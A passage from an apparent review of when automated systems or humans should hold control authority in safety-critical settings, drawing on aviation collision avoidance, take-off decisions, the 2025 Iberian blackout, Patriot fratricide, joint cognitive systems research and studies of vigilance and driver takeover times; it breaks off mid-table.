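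Hobbs and Li (2023) explain in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the engineers chose to make the system manoeuvre only after the point at which a pilot would have done so. When it activates, therefore, the pilot is usually unable to respond or has not seen the danger. The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that pulled up unnecessarily could spoil a mission or injure the pilot. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single mistake.

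The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s with digital flight controls in 2014. By 2023, it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. This evidence is unusually direct, because a pilot who had not reacted two seconds before impact would almost certainly have died without the system. Hobbs and Li give no count of unnecessary activations to compare with the lives saved. The system uses no machine learning. It is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a more complex controller, in this case the human pilot.

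### An engine failure near take-off decision speed

When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, there is one obvious remedy, but during take-off the right action can reverse within a second. If an engine fails below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. If it fails above V1, the pilot should continue, climb on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, among other things. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and, if so, pull back the throttles.

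Inagaki used a probabilistic model to work out who should have authority over this decision. In the model, the sensor may give a false alert, and the pilot may misjudge the alert or hesitate because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Inagaki compared the expected loss under each arrangement, given that an alert had sounded.

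A simpler version with invented figures shows how the comparison works. Let p be the probability that the alert is genuine, F the cost of an unnecessary abort, L the cost of an abort that starts too late to stop on the runway, and h the probability that the pilot of an aircraft with a failed engine starts the abort too late. Assume that a computer aborts at once on every alert before V1. It is never late, but it also aborts on false alerts, so its expected loss is (1 − p)·F. Assume also, generously, that the pilot always recognises a false alert and continues. The pilot's expected loss is then p·h·L. The computer should have authority when

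p·h·L > (1 − p)·F

Suppose four alerts in five are genuine and a late abort causes 100 units of harm. An unnecessary abort causes more harm as the aircraft gets faster, because stopping becomes harder.

| Time left before V1 | Chance that the pilot is late (h) | Cost of an unnecessary abort (F) | Pilot's expected loss | Computer's expected loss | Better authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | Pilot |
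| 3 seconds | 0.5% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |
| 1 second | 30% | 4 | 24 | 0.8 | Computer |

Within seven seconds, the pilot's expected loss goes from less than half the computer's to 30 times as much. Both still judge engines as well as before, but the pilot's advantage is the ability to reject false alerts, and there is no longer time to use it. A less reliable sensor delays the point at which the computer becomes the better choice. If only half the alerts are genuine, the pilot is still better at three seconds (an expected loss of 0.25 against 1), but the computer is better at one second (2 against 15).

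Inagaki's fuller model gives the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances. He concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

An alternative is to keep the pilot in charge and improve the display. The usual display shows "Engine failure", which means abort before V1 and continue after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki concluded from his analysis that a pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display also showed "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments, he, Takae and Moray found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the person and the computer.

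The model is hard to apply because airlines would need good estimates of how often pilots hesitate at each speed, and someone would have to put a number on how bad a crash would be. The best arrangement can also depend on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki describes a simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Operators finished an emergency procedure fastest when the computer acted unless they vetoed it, but their mental workload was lowest when it acted without giving them a veto.

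### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A power grid shows what happens when many automatic systems act alone at once. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to several factors that together made the voltage rise rapidly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the findings in detail.

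| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, across Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
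| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Voltage in a grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. If equipment in an area supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs, the voltage there rises. Grid operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

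People had time to act in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting power lines, ten of them at 400 kilovolts according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). But these measures also left less current flowing in each line, and a lightly loaded line absorbs less reactive power, so voltages rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Voltages were still within their limits at 12:32, so a conventional display might not have shown anything urgent.

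People could not have acted fast enough in the next minute. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected when the voltage rise began. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and another 22 before the grid began to lose synchronism. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically, such as suitably controlled generators, could have limited the voltage.

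Many automatic controls in the grid made things worse. Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate this proportion at a typical power factor of 0.98 as tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2. When large plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid therefore lost about 100 megavolt-amperes of reactive absorption. The disconnection near Granada removed another 165. The voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected to protect themselves, which removed still more absorption. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third one second later.

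Some plants disconnected too readily. The panel found protective relays with thresholds below the required levels, and others that tripped at once, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the high-voltage side of the grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. Even correct relay settings left little margin, because the rules allowed some plants to disconnect at 435 kilovolts.

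Load shedding also failed to help. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which is the right response to a simple shortage of generation. Bialek explains that here the customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. The panel found that the scheme worked as its designers intended, but they had designed it for a different kind of emergency.

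The blackout supports automatic action in one respect, since nobody could have controlled the grid by hand in the final minute. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, and Spain has started to use renewable plants to control voltage. By October 2026 it had enabled 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewable capacity that could do this, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*.

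But machines acting alone also caused the blackout. Disconnecting is safe for a single solar farm, but not for the grid if hundreds of farms do it together. Requiring human approval for each disconnection would not have solved this, and could have left equipment to burn out. Engineers needed to check beforehand what the relays would do in combination. Albustami and Taha have developed a method that predicts whether one disconnection will set off others before slower controls can respond. In a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. With such a warning, operators might have used the ten quiet minutes before 12:32 to reconnect reactors.

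### The Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft

The harm from a wrong action is much harder to accept when the machine controls a weapon. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In another incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had targeted the aircraft.

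The case for automatic fire rests on the speed of ballistic missiles. To use illustrative speeds, a missile at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 30 kilometres in 20 seconds, while an aircraft at 250 metres a second takes two minutes. If an aircraft is misclassified as a missile, the operators may therefore believe that they must act within 20 seconds when they could have spent a minute checking. Even with a veto, they can do little in 20 seconds except rely on the classification.

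*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army review of human factors in air defence, reports that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. It also reports "an unacceptable number of fratricidal engagements" due to misclassified tracks. It traces the operators' difficulties to the change from controlling the system to supervising it, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators.

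In their review, Hawley and colleagues do not recommend a return to manual control, because they consider modern air defence too complex for it, and they expect more automation. They conclude that supervising is a different job from operating, and that armies must choose and train people for it and design systems to support it. These measures would help operators who have a minute or two. But probably no training would let a supervisor reliably correct a classification in a few seconds when the evidence on the screen comes from the same radar that misled the computer.

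A low error rate is not enough either, if real targets are rare. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles during a war. If it recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it will label 20 objects as missiles, and half of them will be friendly aircraft. In the notation of the take-off example, p is only 0.5, and F is now the harm of killing a crew.

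### Limiting machines to mistakes people can accept

The usual limit on machine authority is necessity. Harel argues in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* that automation should override a person only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. This limit is too weak by itself, because it would allow the Patriot missile-defense system to fire automatically at anything it classified as a ballistic missile.

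A better reply to the Patriot incidents is that, when time is short, a machine should act alone only if people know the worst result of a mistaken action and can accept it. A train that brakes unnecessarily will arrive late. Auto GCAS may spoil an attack run if it activates when it isn't needed. An automatic switch that connects one shunt reactor too many lowers the voltage, but it can disconnect the reactor again. Firing a missile at an aircraft fails the condition because a mistaken hit can't be undone.

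Since the Iberian blackout, any assessment of the worst result of letting a machine act alone also has to account for what other machines will do at the same moment. Losing one solar farm is acceptable, so a regulator who assessed each farm separately could have approved every relay. The worst result is harder to assess when many machines belong to different companies, because no single company can see the combined effect.

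Some situations have no acceptable option. Near V1, either aborting or continuing the take-off can end in a crash. An air-defence crew that holds its fire may let a real missile through. The condition then rules out every action, but doing nothing can also kill people, so somebody has to compare the expected losses, as Inagaki did. They have to do this beforehand and assign numbers to outcomes that many people would rather not quantify.

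Designers can sometimes reduce the harm a mistake would cause before they give a machine authority to act alone. Commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of the area where Patriot fires automatically, or allow automatic fire only at objects too fast to be aircraft. Aircraft manufacturers already have to show that an airliner can continue its take-off after losing an engine at V1, which makes continuing much safer.

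A car in fast traffic is harder to protect in this way. Engineers could limit it to braking in its own lane, which is predictable and often the least dangerous response. But even braking can kill, so requiring that the worst result be acceptable would keep the car off fast roads. People would then drive instead, and they also have only seconds to choose and can make equally deadly mistakes.

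## The view that people and machines should be designed as one control system

In the 2002 collision over southern Germany, an air traffic controller contradicted one crew's collision-avoidance system without knowing that the systems had issued instructions. If the instructions had appeared on the controller's screen, the controller would probably not have contradicted them, and the pilots could have kept their authority.

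Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Gary Klein, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson want design to begin with the exchanges between person and machine. Hollnagel and Woods argued in the 1980s that a person and a machine controlling a process together form a single system, which they later called a joint cognitive system. Nobody can predict how well this system will perform by studying the person and the machine separately. On this view, performance depends on how the two exchange information and authority as the situation changes, so designers should not start by asking who has control.

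Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and ... control systems*, point out that a modern control room contains several automatic systems at different levels. Some of these systems do not exchange data, and an operator may act on the process at the same time as they do. Automation can also in effect control the operator, as when a pilot gets a ground-proximity warning to "pull up". Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale leaves out much of this.

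### Hollnagel's four control modes

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model (1993) describes how much control people have over a situation. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, explains the model's four modes, which the fuel tank can illustrate.

| Mode | How the operator chooses the next action | At the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | From long-term goals and likely consequences | Arranges a spare tank before the transfer begins |
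| Tactical | From a known procedure or short-term plan | Follows the written steps when the alarm sounds |
| Opportunistic | From whatever stands out, often by habit | Deals with the loudest alarm first |
| Scrambled | Almost at random | Tries one control after another without waiting for an effect |

The main influence on operators' control is how much time they believe they have. As that time shrinks, they stop planning, then abandon procedures, and finally panic, which is called the scrambled mode. A wrong action in this mode makes things worse because it uses up time and leaves the goal further away. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the operator feels less rushed and regains some control. Control also depends on the actual time available, the speed of the process, the operator's skill, the help at hand and the interface.

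The model depends on how much time operators think they have, so a display that shows how many minutes remain could help them even without giving them more time. A false sense of urgency can do harm, as it may have when Patriot crews saw aircraft labelled as missiles.

Stanton and colleagues tested whether people move through the modes in order. They asked 24 teams of four, mostly students, to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network, and classified each minute of video by mode. Of 280 changes of mode, 275 were between neighbouring modes. A second researcher classified three of the recordings and largely agreed with the first. This is good support for the order, though a researcher who knows the model may classify an ambiguous minute as the neighbouring mode.

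The experiment varied where team members sat and which display they used, so it did not test the claim about time. Teams in one room spent less time in the scrambled mode than teams who sat apart and used a realistic picture of the network. The task and its length were the same for both, so the difference had a cause other than time.

### What a person and a machine need from each other

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) made interdependence the central idea in designing robots that work less like tools and more like teammates. Johnson and his colleagues developed it into a method in *Coactive Design* (2014). Some dependencies are hard, meaning one party cannot do the task without the other. Others are soft, as when a colleague who isn't needed for a job warns of a hazard. Johnson and his co-authors have observed that soft dependencies often separate great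 teams from good ones.

Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate also has to direct the dog. Similarly, an operator who hands a task to a computer has to set the computer's goals and notice when it stops working. A designer who only divides the tasks between operator and computer may overlook this extra work.

To manage such dependencies, each party needs three things from the other:

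- Observability: each can see the other's relevant state and intentions. An automatic shut-off for the fuel tank could show that it has started to close the valve.
- Predictability: each can rely on what the other will do. The shut-off could always act at the same level.
- Directability: each can influence the other. The operator could tell the shut-off to start earlier when the flow is high.

These properties apply to the operator as well as the machine. If the shut-off can detect that the operator is already closing the valve, for example, it need not sound an alarm. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each property as the work requires, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

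Designers using the method list every task and the abilities it requires. They rate how well each party could do the task alone and how much the others could help, then repeat the ratings with a different party in the lead. If a robot recognises objects unreliably and a person could check them, the designers may add a way for the robot to ask. Terrence Fong had built such a system by 2001. His robot could ask a person, "Are these rocks?", and decided for itself if no answer came in time, so the person could improve the decision without being able to hold it up.

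### How to draw a landing clearance

Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework is a way to draw these exchanges on a timeline. Analysts begin by mapping the processes and deciding who or what controls each one. An air traffic controller handling two aircraft controls two processes. If both aircraft need the same runway, the processes depend on each other until one aircraft is out of the way.

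The analysts then use six levels to sort what people and machines perceive, decide and do. The top two levels concern why something is happening, the middle two concern what the system does, and the bottom two concern how it does it.

| Level | What it covers | Example from air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | An aircraft is ready to land |
| 5. Effects | The overall goals | Keep aircraft apart and limit delay |
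| 4. Values | Priorities, trade-offs and calculated measures | How congested the airspace is |
| 3. Generic | Plans and procedures that suit many situations | The usual landing procedure |
| 2. Implementations | How a plan applies in this case | Whether this runway is clear |
| 1. Physical | Objects and their state | An aircraft's position |

Finally, analysts draw a diagram called the score, after sheet music. It has six horizontal lines, one for each level, and time runs from left to right. Analysts mark a P where someone perceives information, a D where someone decides and an A where someone acts. Lundberg and Johansson use the example of an episode from a control tower simulator, in which a controller clears an aircraft to land.

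| Order | What the controller does | Mark | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar | P | 1 |
| 2 | Recognises that the aircraft is ready to land | D | 6 |
| 3 | Reads the wind | P | 1 |
| 4 | Decides whether the wind suits the planned landing | D | 3 |
| 5 | Gives the pilot the wind | A | 1 |
| 6 | Turns to the question of whether the runway is clear | D | 2 |
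| 7 | Looks along the runway | Several Ps | 1 |
| 8 | Concludes that the aircraft can land | D | 6 |
| 9 | Clears the aircraft to land and names the runway | Two As | 3 and 1 |

Every P is on line 1, at the bottom, but the Ds are on lines 2, 3 and 6. The tower's equipment shows objects, and the controller has to work out what they mean. In a design for managing drones over cities, a coloured map shows congestion and the operator can set a limit on it directly, so the P, D and A are all on line 4. If the operator doubts the computer's choices and checks each drone it has refused, the work drops back to line 1.

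Adding times to the landing score can reveal delays. Suppose the controller finishes looking along the runway at 12 seconds and clears the aircraft at 15, and the aircraft will touch down at 75. A second aircraft calls at 25 seconds and occupies the controller until 50. If a vehicle drives onto the runway at 30 seconds, the controller will not see it until 50, which leaves 25 seconds before touchdown. The controller has followed the procedure for both aircraft, but nobody is watching the runway because the two processes overlap.

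Lundberg and Johansson suggest that a computer could infer from a landing clearance that the controller should have checked the runway. It could then check where the controller had looked, compare this with data from its own sensors, and keep monitoring the runway while the clearance was in force. This would close the gap without taking any authority from the controller. They caution that a computer may not be able to tell what a controller is doing from eye movements alone, because different tasks can involve similar eye movements.

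### Late discovery in the air, at sea and on the railway

*Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) used the framework to compare air, sea and rail traffic control in Sweden. In workshops, two or three experienced operators from each field worked through a case that was difficult but not unusual. In all three cases, information about the problem had been available for some time before the operator noticed it.

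In the air traffic case, two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. A conflict-detection tool detected and displayed the conflict, but the controller noticed it only during a later scan of the traffic and then used the tool as confirmation. The score shows the tool's detection and the controller's as separate moments, and the time between them was lost. At sea, a ship missed a turn and headed for shallow water. On the railway, an operator had left a signal at stop and learned of the mistake when the driver halted the train and telephoned.

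The operators discovered the problems late, so they had to respond immediately, with little or no room to set priorities. While they worked, the danger kept growing in the air and at sea, but the train was already in a safe state and only the delays grew. The ship was arguably the hardest case. Swedish vessel traffic operators can advise a ship but not command it, so the operator had to work out by radio what the crew was doing. This took the operator away from the rest of the traffic for longer than in the other two cases.

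Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the shift between watching all the traffic and working on one problem. They doubt that another alarm alone would help much, since the air traffic tool had already displayed the conflict. Their evidence cannot show how many seconds an operator typically loses, because they studied only one case in each field, reconstructed it from operators' accounts, and did not focus on exact timing.

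### Asking for help before a handover

A machine that reaches its limits usually sounds an alarm and abruptly hands control to a person. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, proposes that the machine instead request help early and keep controlling the process while it waits.

In their example, a future air traffic system resolves conflicts by itself while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. Two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the required 5 nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is permitted but makes the flight longer. The neighbouring controller could probably agree to an exception, but the system has no authority to ask for one.

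Nylin and colleagues would have the system explain that the best solution needs a 1.7-mile exception, report that it has found no conflicting traffic in the next sector, and ask the controller whether this is acceptable. That question is about goals and rules, which the controller is already working on. If the system instead asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right, which is a level 3 question, the controller would have to study the radar and compare the routes before answering.

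The system also has to choose when to ask. Suppose it needs an answer by 12:10. Its designers have set two minutes as the least time the controller must have to answer, and the controller has chosen not to receive questions more than eight minutes before the deadline, so the question can appear between 12:02 and 12:08. The system estimates the controller's workload, for example from eye movements and use of the controls, and waits for a suitable moment. If there is none, it turns the aircraft left without asking. It does the same if the controller has not answered by 12:10, so a missing answer lengthens the flight by some miles but does not endanger anyone.

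This is a sensible way to use a person's knowledge without making the process wait for it. But Nylin and colleagues intend it only for non-critical situations and leave critical ones to alarms and backup systems, so it does not solve the problem of sudden takeover where that matters most. They also used a scripted simulation of a system that does not exist, so they have not shown that a computer can judge a controller's workload well enough.

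Nylin and colleagues expect that controllers would no longer need to monitor the system continuously, because it would request their input when necessary. That would work only for limits the system can detect. If it misclassified an aircraft but detected no uncertainty, it would not request input.

### Advice, joint decisions and full AI control

Researchers and infrastructure operators have applied similar ideas to AI in power grids, railways and air traffic. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, divide the interaction between people and AI into three modes:

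- In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest options, but the operator carries out every action.
- In joint decision-making, the AI and the operator can both observe, decide and act. Each therefore has to know what the other is doing, and when.
- In full AI-based control, the AI performs simple functions by itself. The operator chooses and combines them, ideally without having to intervene in any of them.

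The right mode depends on the situation and on what the people and machines can do. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a calculation that can help with the choice. The "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. At the fuel tank's slower flow, the deadline is 15 minutes after the disturbance begins. Carrying out the decision takes 1 minute and closing the valve takes 3, so the last time to decide is at 11 minutes. The operator decides at 10 minutes. If the operator also had to spend 2 minutes checking an AI system's suggestion, the decision would come too late unless the suggestion shortened the 6 minutes of diagnosis.

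The takeover problem remains under full AI control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require the system to fall back to less automation after a fault and let people intervene in detail. An operator who has been combining functions at a high level would then have to switch to low-level control, perhaps with little warning.

The framework's main practical example is GridOptions, a tool used in a transmission operator's control room. It flags power lines that may become overloaded within the next 24 hours and offers operators several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. It supports only full human control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would explore the other modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. Because GridOptions works so far ahead, it is weak evidence about what happens when operators have only minutes to act.

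### Predictions, inspections and results

Hollnagel's model predicts that teams with less time will spend more of it in the opportunistic and scrambled modes. Researchers could test this by giving half the teams on the gas network less time. The Joint Control Framework predicts less. Its scores can show where a delay could occur, but not how likely one is. Safety analysts assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. This figure is crude, but a company can check it against its own records.

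A regulator could still use scores if designers added measured times. For each important episode, the designer would have to show that the operator gets the necessary information before the deadline for deciding, and that no other process needs attention at that moment. Inspectors could then compare the score with what crews do in a simulator. This would test more than the British 30-minute rule for nuclear plants, but it would take much more work. The results would also depend on who chose the episodes and placed the marks. In the traffic study, an expert in the method reviewed the levels from the workshops and corrected those that seemed wrong.

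Nylin and colleagues report David Kaber's objection that engineers must eventually specify who does what in each situation, and that levels of automation are a convenient way to do it. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reply that these levels predict workload poorly in complex work. Both points can be true. A score records who does what, but only for the one episode it depicts, and engineers also need rules for episodes that nobody has drawn.

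There is little evidence that these methods improve results. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledged when they published their framework that nobody had yet applied it through a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it took. Mussi and colleagues say there is not yet a general "cookbook" for designing such interaction. Coactive design has a better record. Johnson and colleagues used it in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition with 26 teams from eight countries, and their institute's team came first. But the team may have won because it had better engineers, and a competition does not compare the same robot with and without the method.

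Lundberg and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the demand for experiments. They argue that description has to come first, because the situations that matter are too rare for researchers to observe and nobody can build a realistic simulation without knowing how such situations develop. Their own study now provides some of that description. Researchers could stage the air traffic conflict in a simulator, give some controllers a redesigned exchange with the detection tool, and measure whether they noticed the conflict sooner than the others.

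## Can a person who has been watching take over in time?

An air traffic controller who notices a conflict sooner still has to understand it and act before the aircraft meet. The three views depend on this ability to different degrees. The view that a person must decide requires people who have been watching to take over reliably in the time the process allows. Advocates of machines that act alone assume that takeover is too slow in the emergencies they have in mind. If so, their machines cannot count on a person as a backup. Designing people and machines as one system is worthwhile here only if designers can remove the causes of slow takeovers.

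If the automatic shut-off on the fuel tank fails, four things could delay the operator who has to take over. The operator may not be paying attention and miss the rising level. They may notice it but not know how fast the fuel is coming in. They may be out of practice, having last closed the valve by hand two years ago. Or they may believe that the shut-off is already closing the valve, and lose minutes wondering why the level is still rising. An alarm helps with inattention and practice helps with a rusty skill, but neither corrects a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing.

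### Lapses of attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. The pointer moved two steps at once twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the person watching had to press a key each time. The session lasted two hours.

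The 25 men in the main experiment missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came between the first and second half hours. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Men who heard after each double step whether they had caught it largely kept theirs up too.

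Even in the first half hour, these men failed more often than the one time in ten that safety analysts typically assume for an operator responding to an alarm. A double step was over in a moment, so it was harder to catch than a rising level in a control room, which stays on the display. But the men had 24 events an hour to look for, which made the test easier than watching a plant that may run for months without a failure. People often miss the first failure of an automatic system and do better on later ones. Most experiments include several failures, so their averages probably overstate how well people do when watching very reliable machines.

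Carmakers have tried to solve this problem by monitoring the driver. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven systems on sale in about 2017 that steered and controlled speed while the driver supervised. Most inferred inattention from the steering wheel, and only Cadillac's used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. The dashboard first showed a message, then the display began to flash at 2 seconds and the car beeped at 15 seconds. At 30 seconds, the system turned off automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow the car.

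A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres before that first beep and 900 before it starts to slow. Warnings like these can regain a driver's drifting attention, but they cannot protect anyone from a hazard that appears in the meantime. Cabrall and colleagues also classified the remedies proposed in influential research on supervising automation. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting people's understanding or making better use of information from their surroundings, while fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role.

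### Losing track of the process

Someone can watch attentively and still understand less than a person who is doing the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with students who made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some decided alone. The others used an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. Depending on the level of automation, it recommended options, acted if the student agreed, acted unless the student objected, or decided everything itself. The system then failed, and the students had to decide without it.

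Students who had used more automation generally took longer to decide after the failure and understood the situation less well. The correlation between automation and performance was −0.84 for both measures, on a scale from −1 to 1 where −1 means that performance never improved and usually fell as automation increased. The students' ratings of their workload showed no such pattern. Those with full automation had noticed the facts in front of them but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant. An alarm would therefore not have helped them much, because they had already seen the information it would have pointed them to.

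The experiment shows the effect clearly because the students had only one task and had never mastered it by hand. For the same reasons, it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in an experienced operator. The students' decisions could also wait while they thought, but a running process can't wait for its operator.

Drivers have worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they use the attention that automation frees for other tasks, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of simulator and road studies. Adaptive cruise control, which only keeps the car's speed and distance, still requires drivers to watch the road, but a highly automated car does not. In partly automated cars, the driver must supervise throughout. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and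 Engagement*, note that some studies of these cars found a workload too low for good performance, while others found one much like that of manual driving.

Experienced people may have the same problem, though the evidence is weaker. In an experiment Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2005, 20 experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the tool worked, they did better with it than without it. When it missed a conflict, they tended to do worse than when they worked by hand all along, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

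### Skills that fade

Manual skill and knowledge of the process seem to fade at different rates in airline pilots, although Bainbridge expected them to fade together. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work that the computers normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

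If this holds elsewhere, an operator who has not run a plant by hand for years may still turn a valve competently but choose the wrong one. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In that case, this practice would help most if they also had to plan the work themselves.

Recent evidence from medicine suggests that AI can have this effect within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Patients and workloads may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not account for the whole drop. Doctors also have more time during an examination than operators have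 in most emergencies.

Engineers usually automate frequent, simple hazards first. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), the industrial engineer David Kaber calls the result a paradox. Drivers leave minor corrections to the car but remain responsible for harder situations, for which they now get less practice. If their skill declines faster than engineers can automate those situations, driving becomes more dangerous for a while even though the cars are improving. Kaber gives no measurements of either rate. He notes that pilots had the same problem when computerised cockpits arrived, although pilots, unlike most drivers, have to pass regular simulator checks.

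### Surprise at what the automation is doing

An alert, informed and practiced operator can still lose time when the automation does something unexpected. Before acting, the operator has to replace one explanation of the situation with another. The new explanation may also be wrong, in which case the operator may spend the remaining time correcting a fault that does not exist.

Training often removes the surprise of a real emergency. In 2013 Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they had all practised, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but when they came at unexpected moments, responses were slower and more varied, and some pilots made mistakes. How quickly a crew responds in a scheduled exercise is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would respond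 on an ordinary day. This is a weakness of the timed trials that regulators use to show that an action is feasible.

In *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017, revised June 2026), Mohrmann and Field tested a strategy for situations that no checklist clearly fits. They gave 14 airline crews a deliberately ambiguous and opaque situation in a simulator. Such a strategy could help with unforeseen failures, which a drill cannot do. But it takes time to apply, so it suits an aircraft at cruising height better than one that has just taken off.

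### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have timed takeovers far more often in cars than anywhere else. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, which gave 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Individual drivers' times must vary more, because each average combines several drivers.

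Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or other device, or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already taken over once in the experiment, and if the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only by a light or message. The effect of an earlier takeover again suggests that drivers will take longer than the average to respond to their first real failure. Times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the distracted drivers were slower and harder to predict.

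A delay of a few seconds can make a takeover too late. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second signals the driver to take over when a stationary lorry is 210 metres ahead, or 7 seconds away. A driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so must start braking within 4.5 seconds of the signal.

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left to the lorry | Result |
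|---|---|---|
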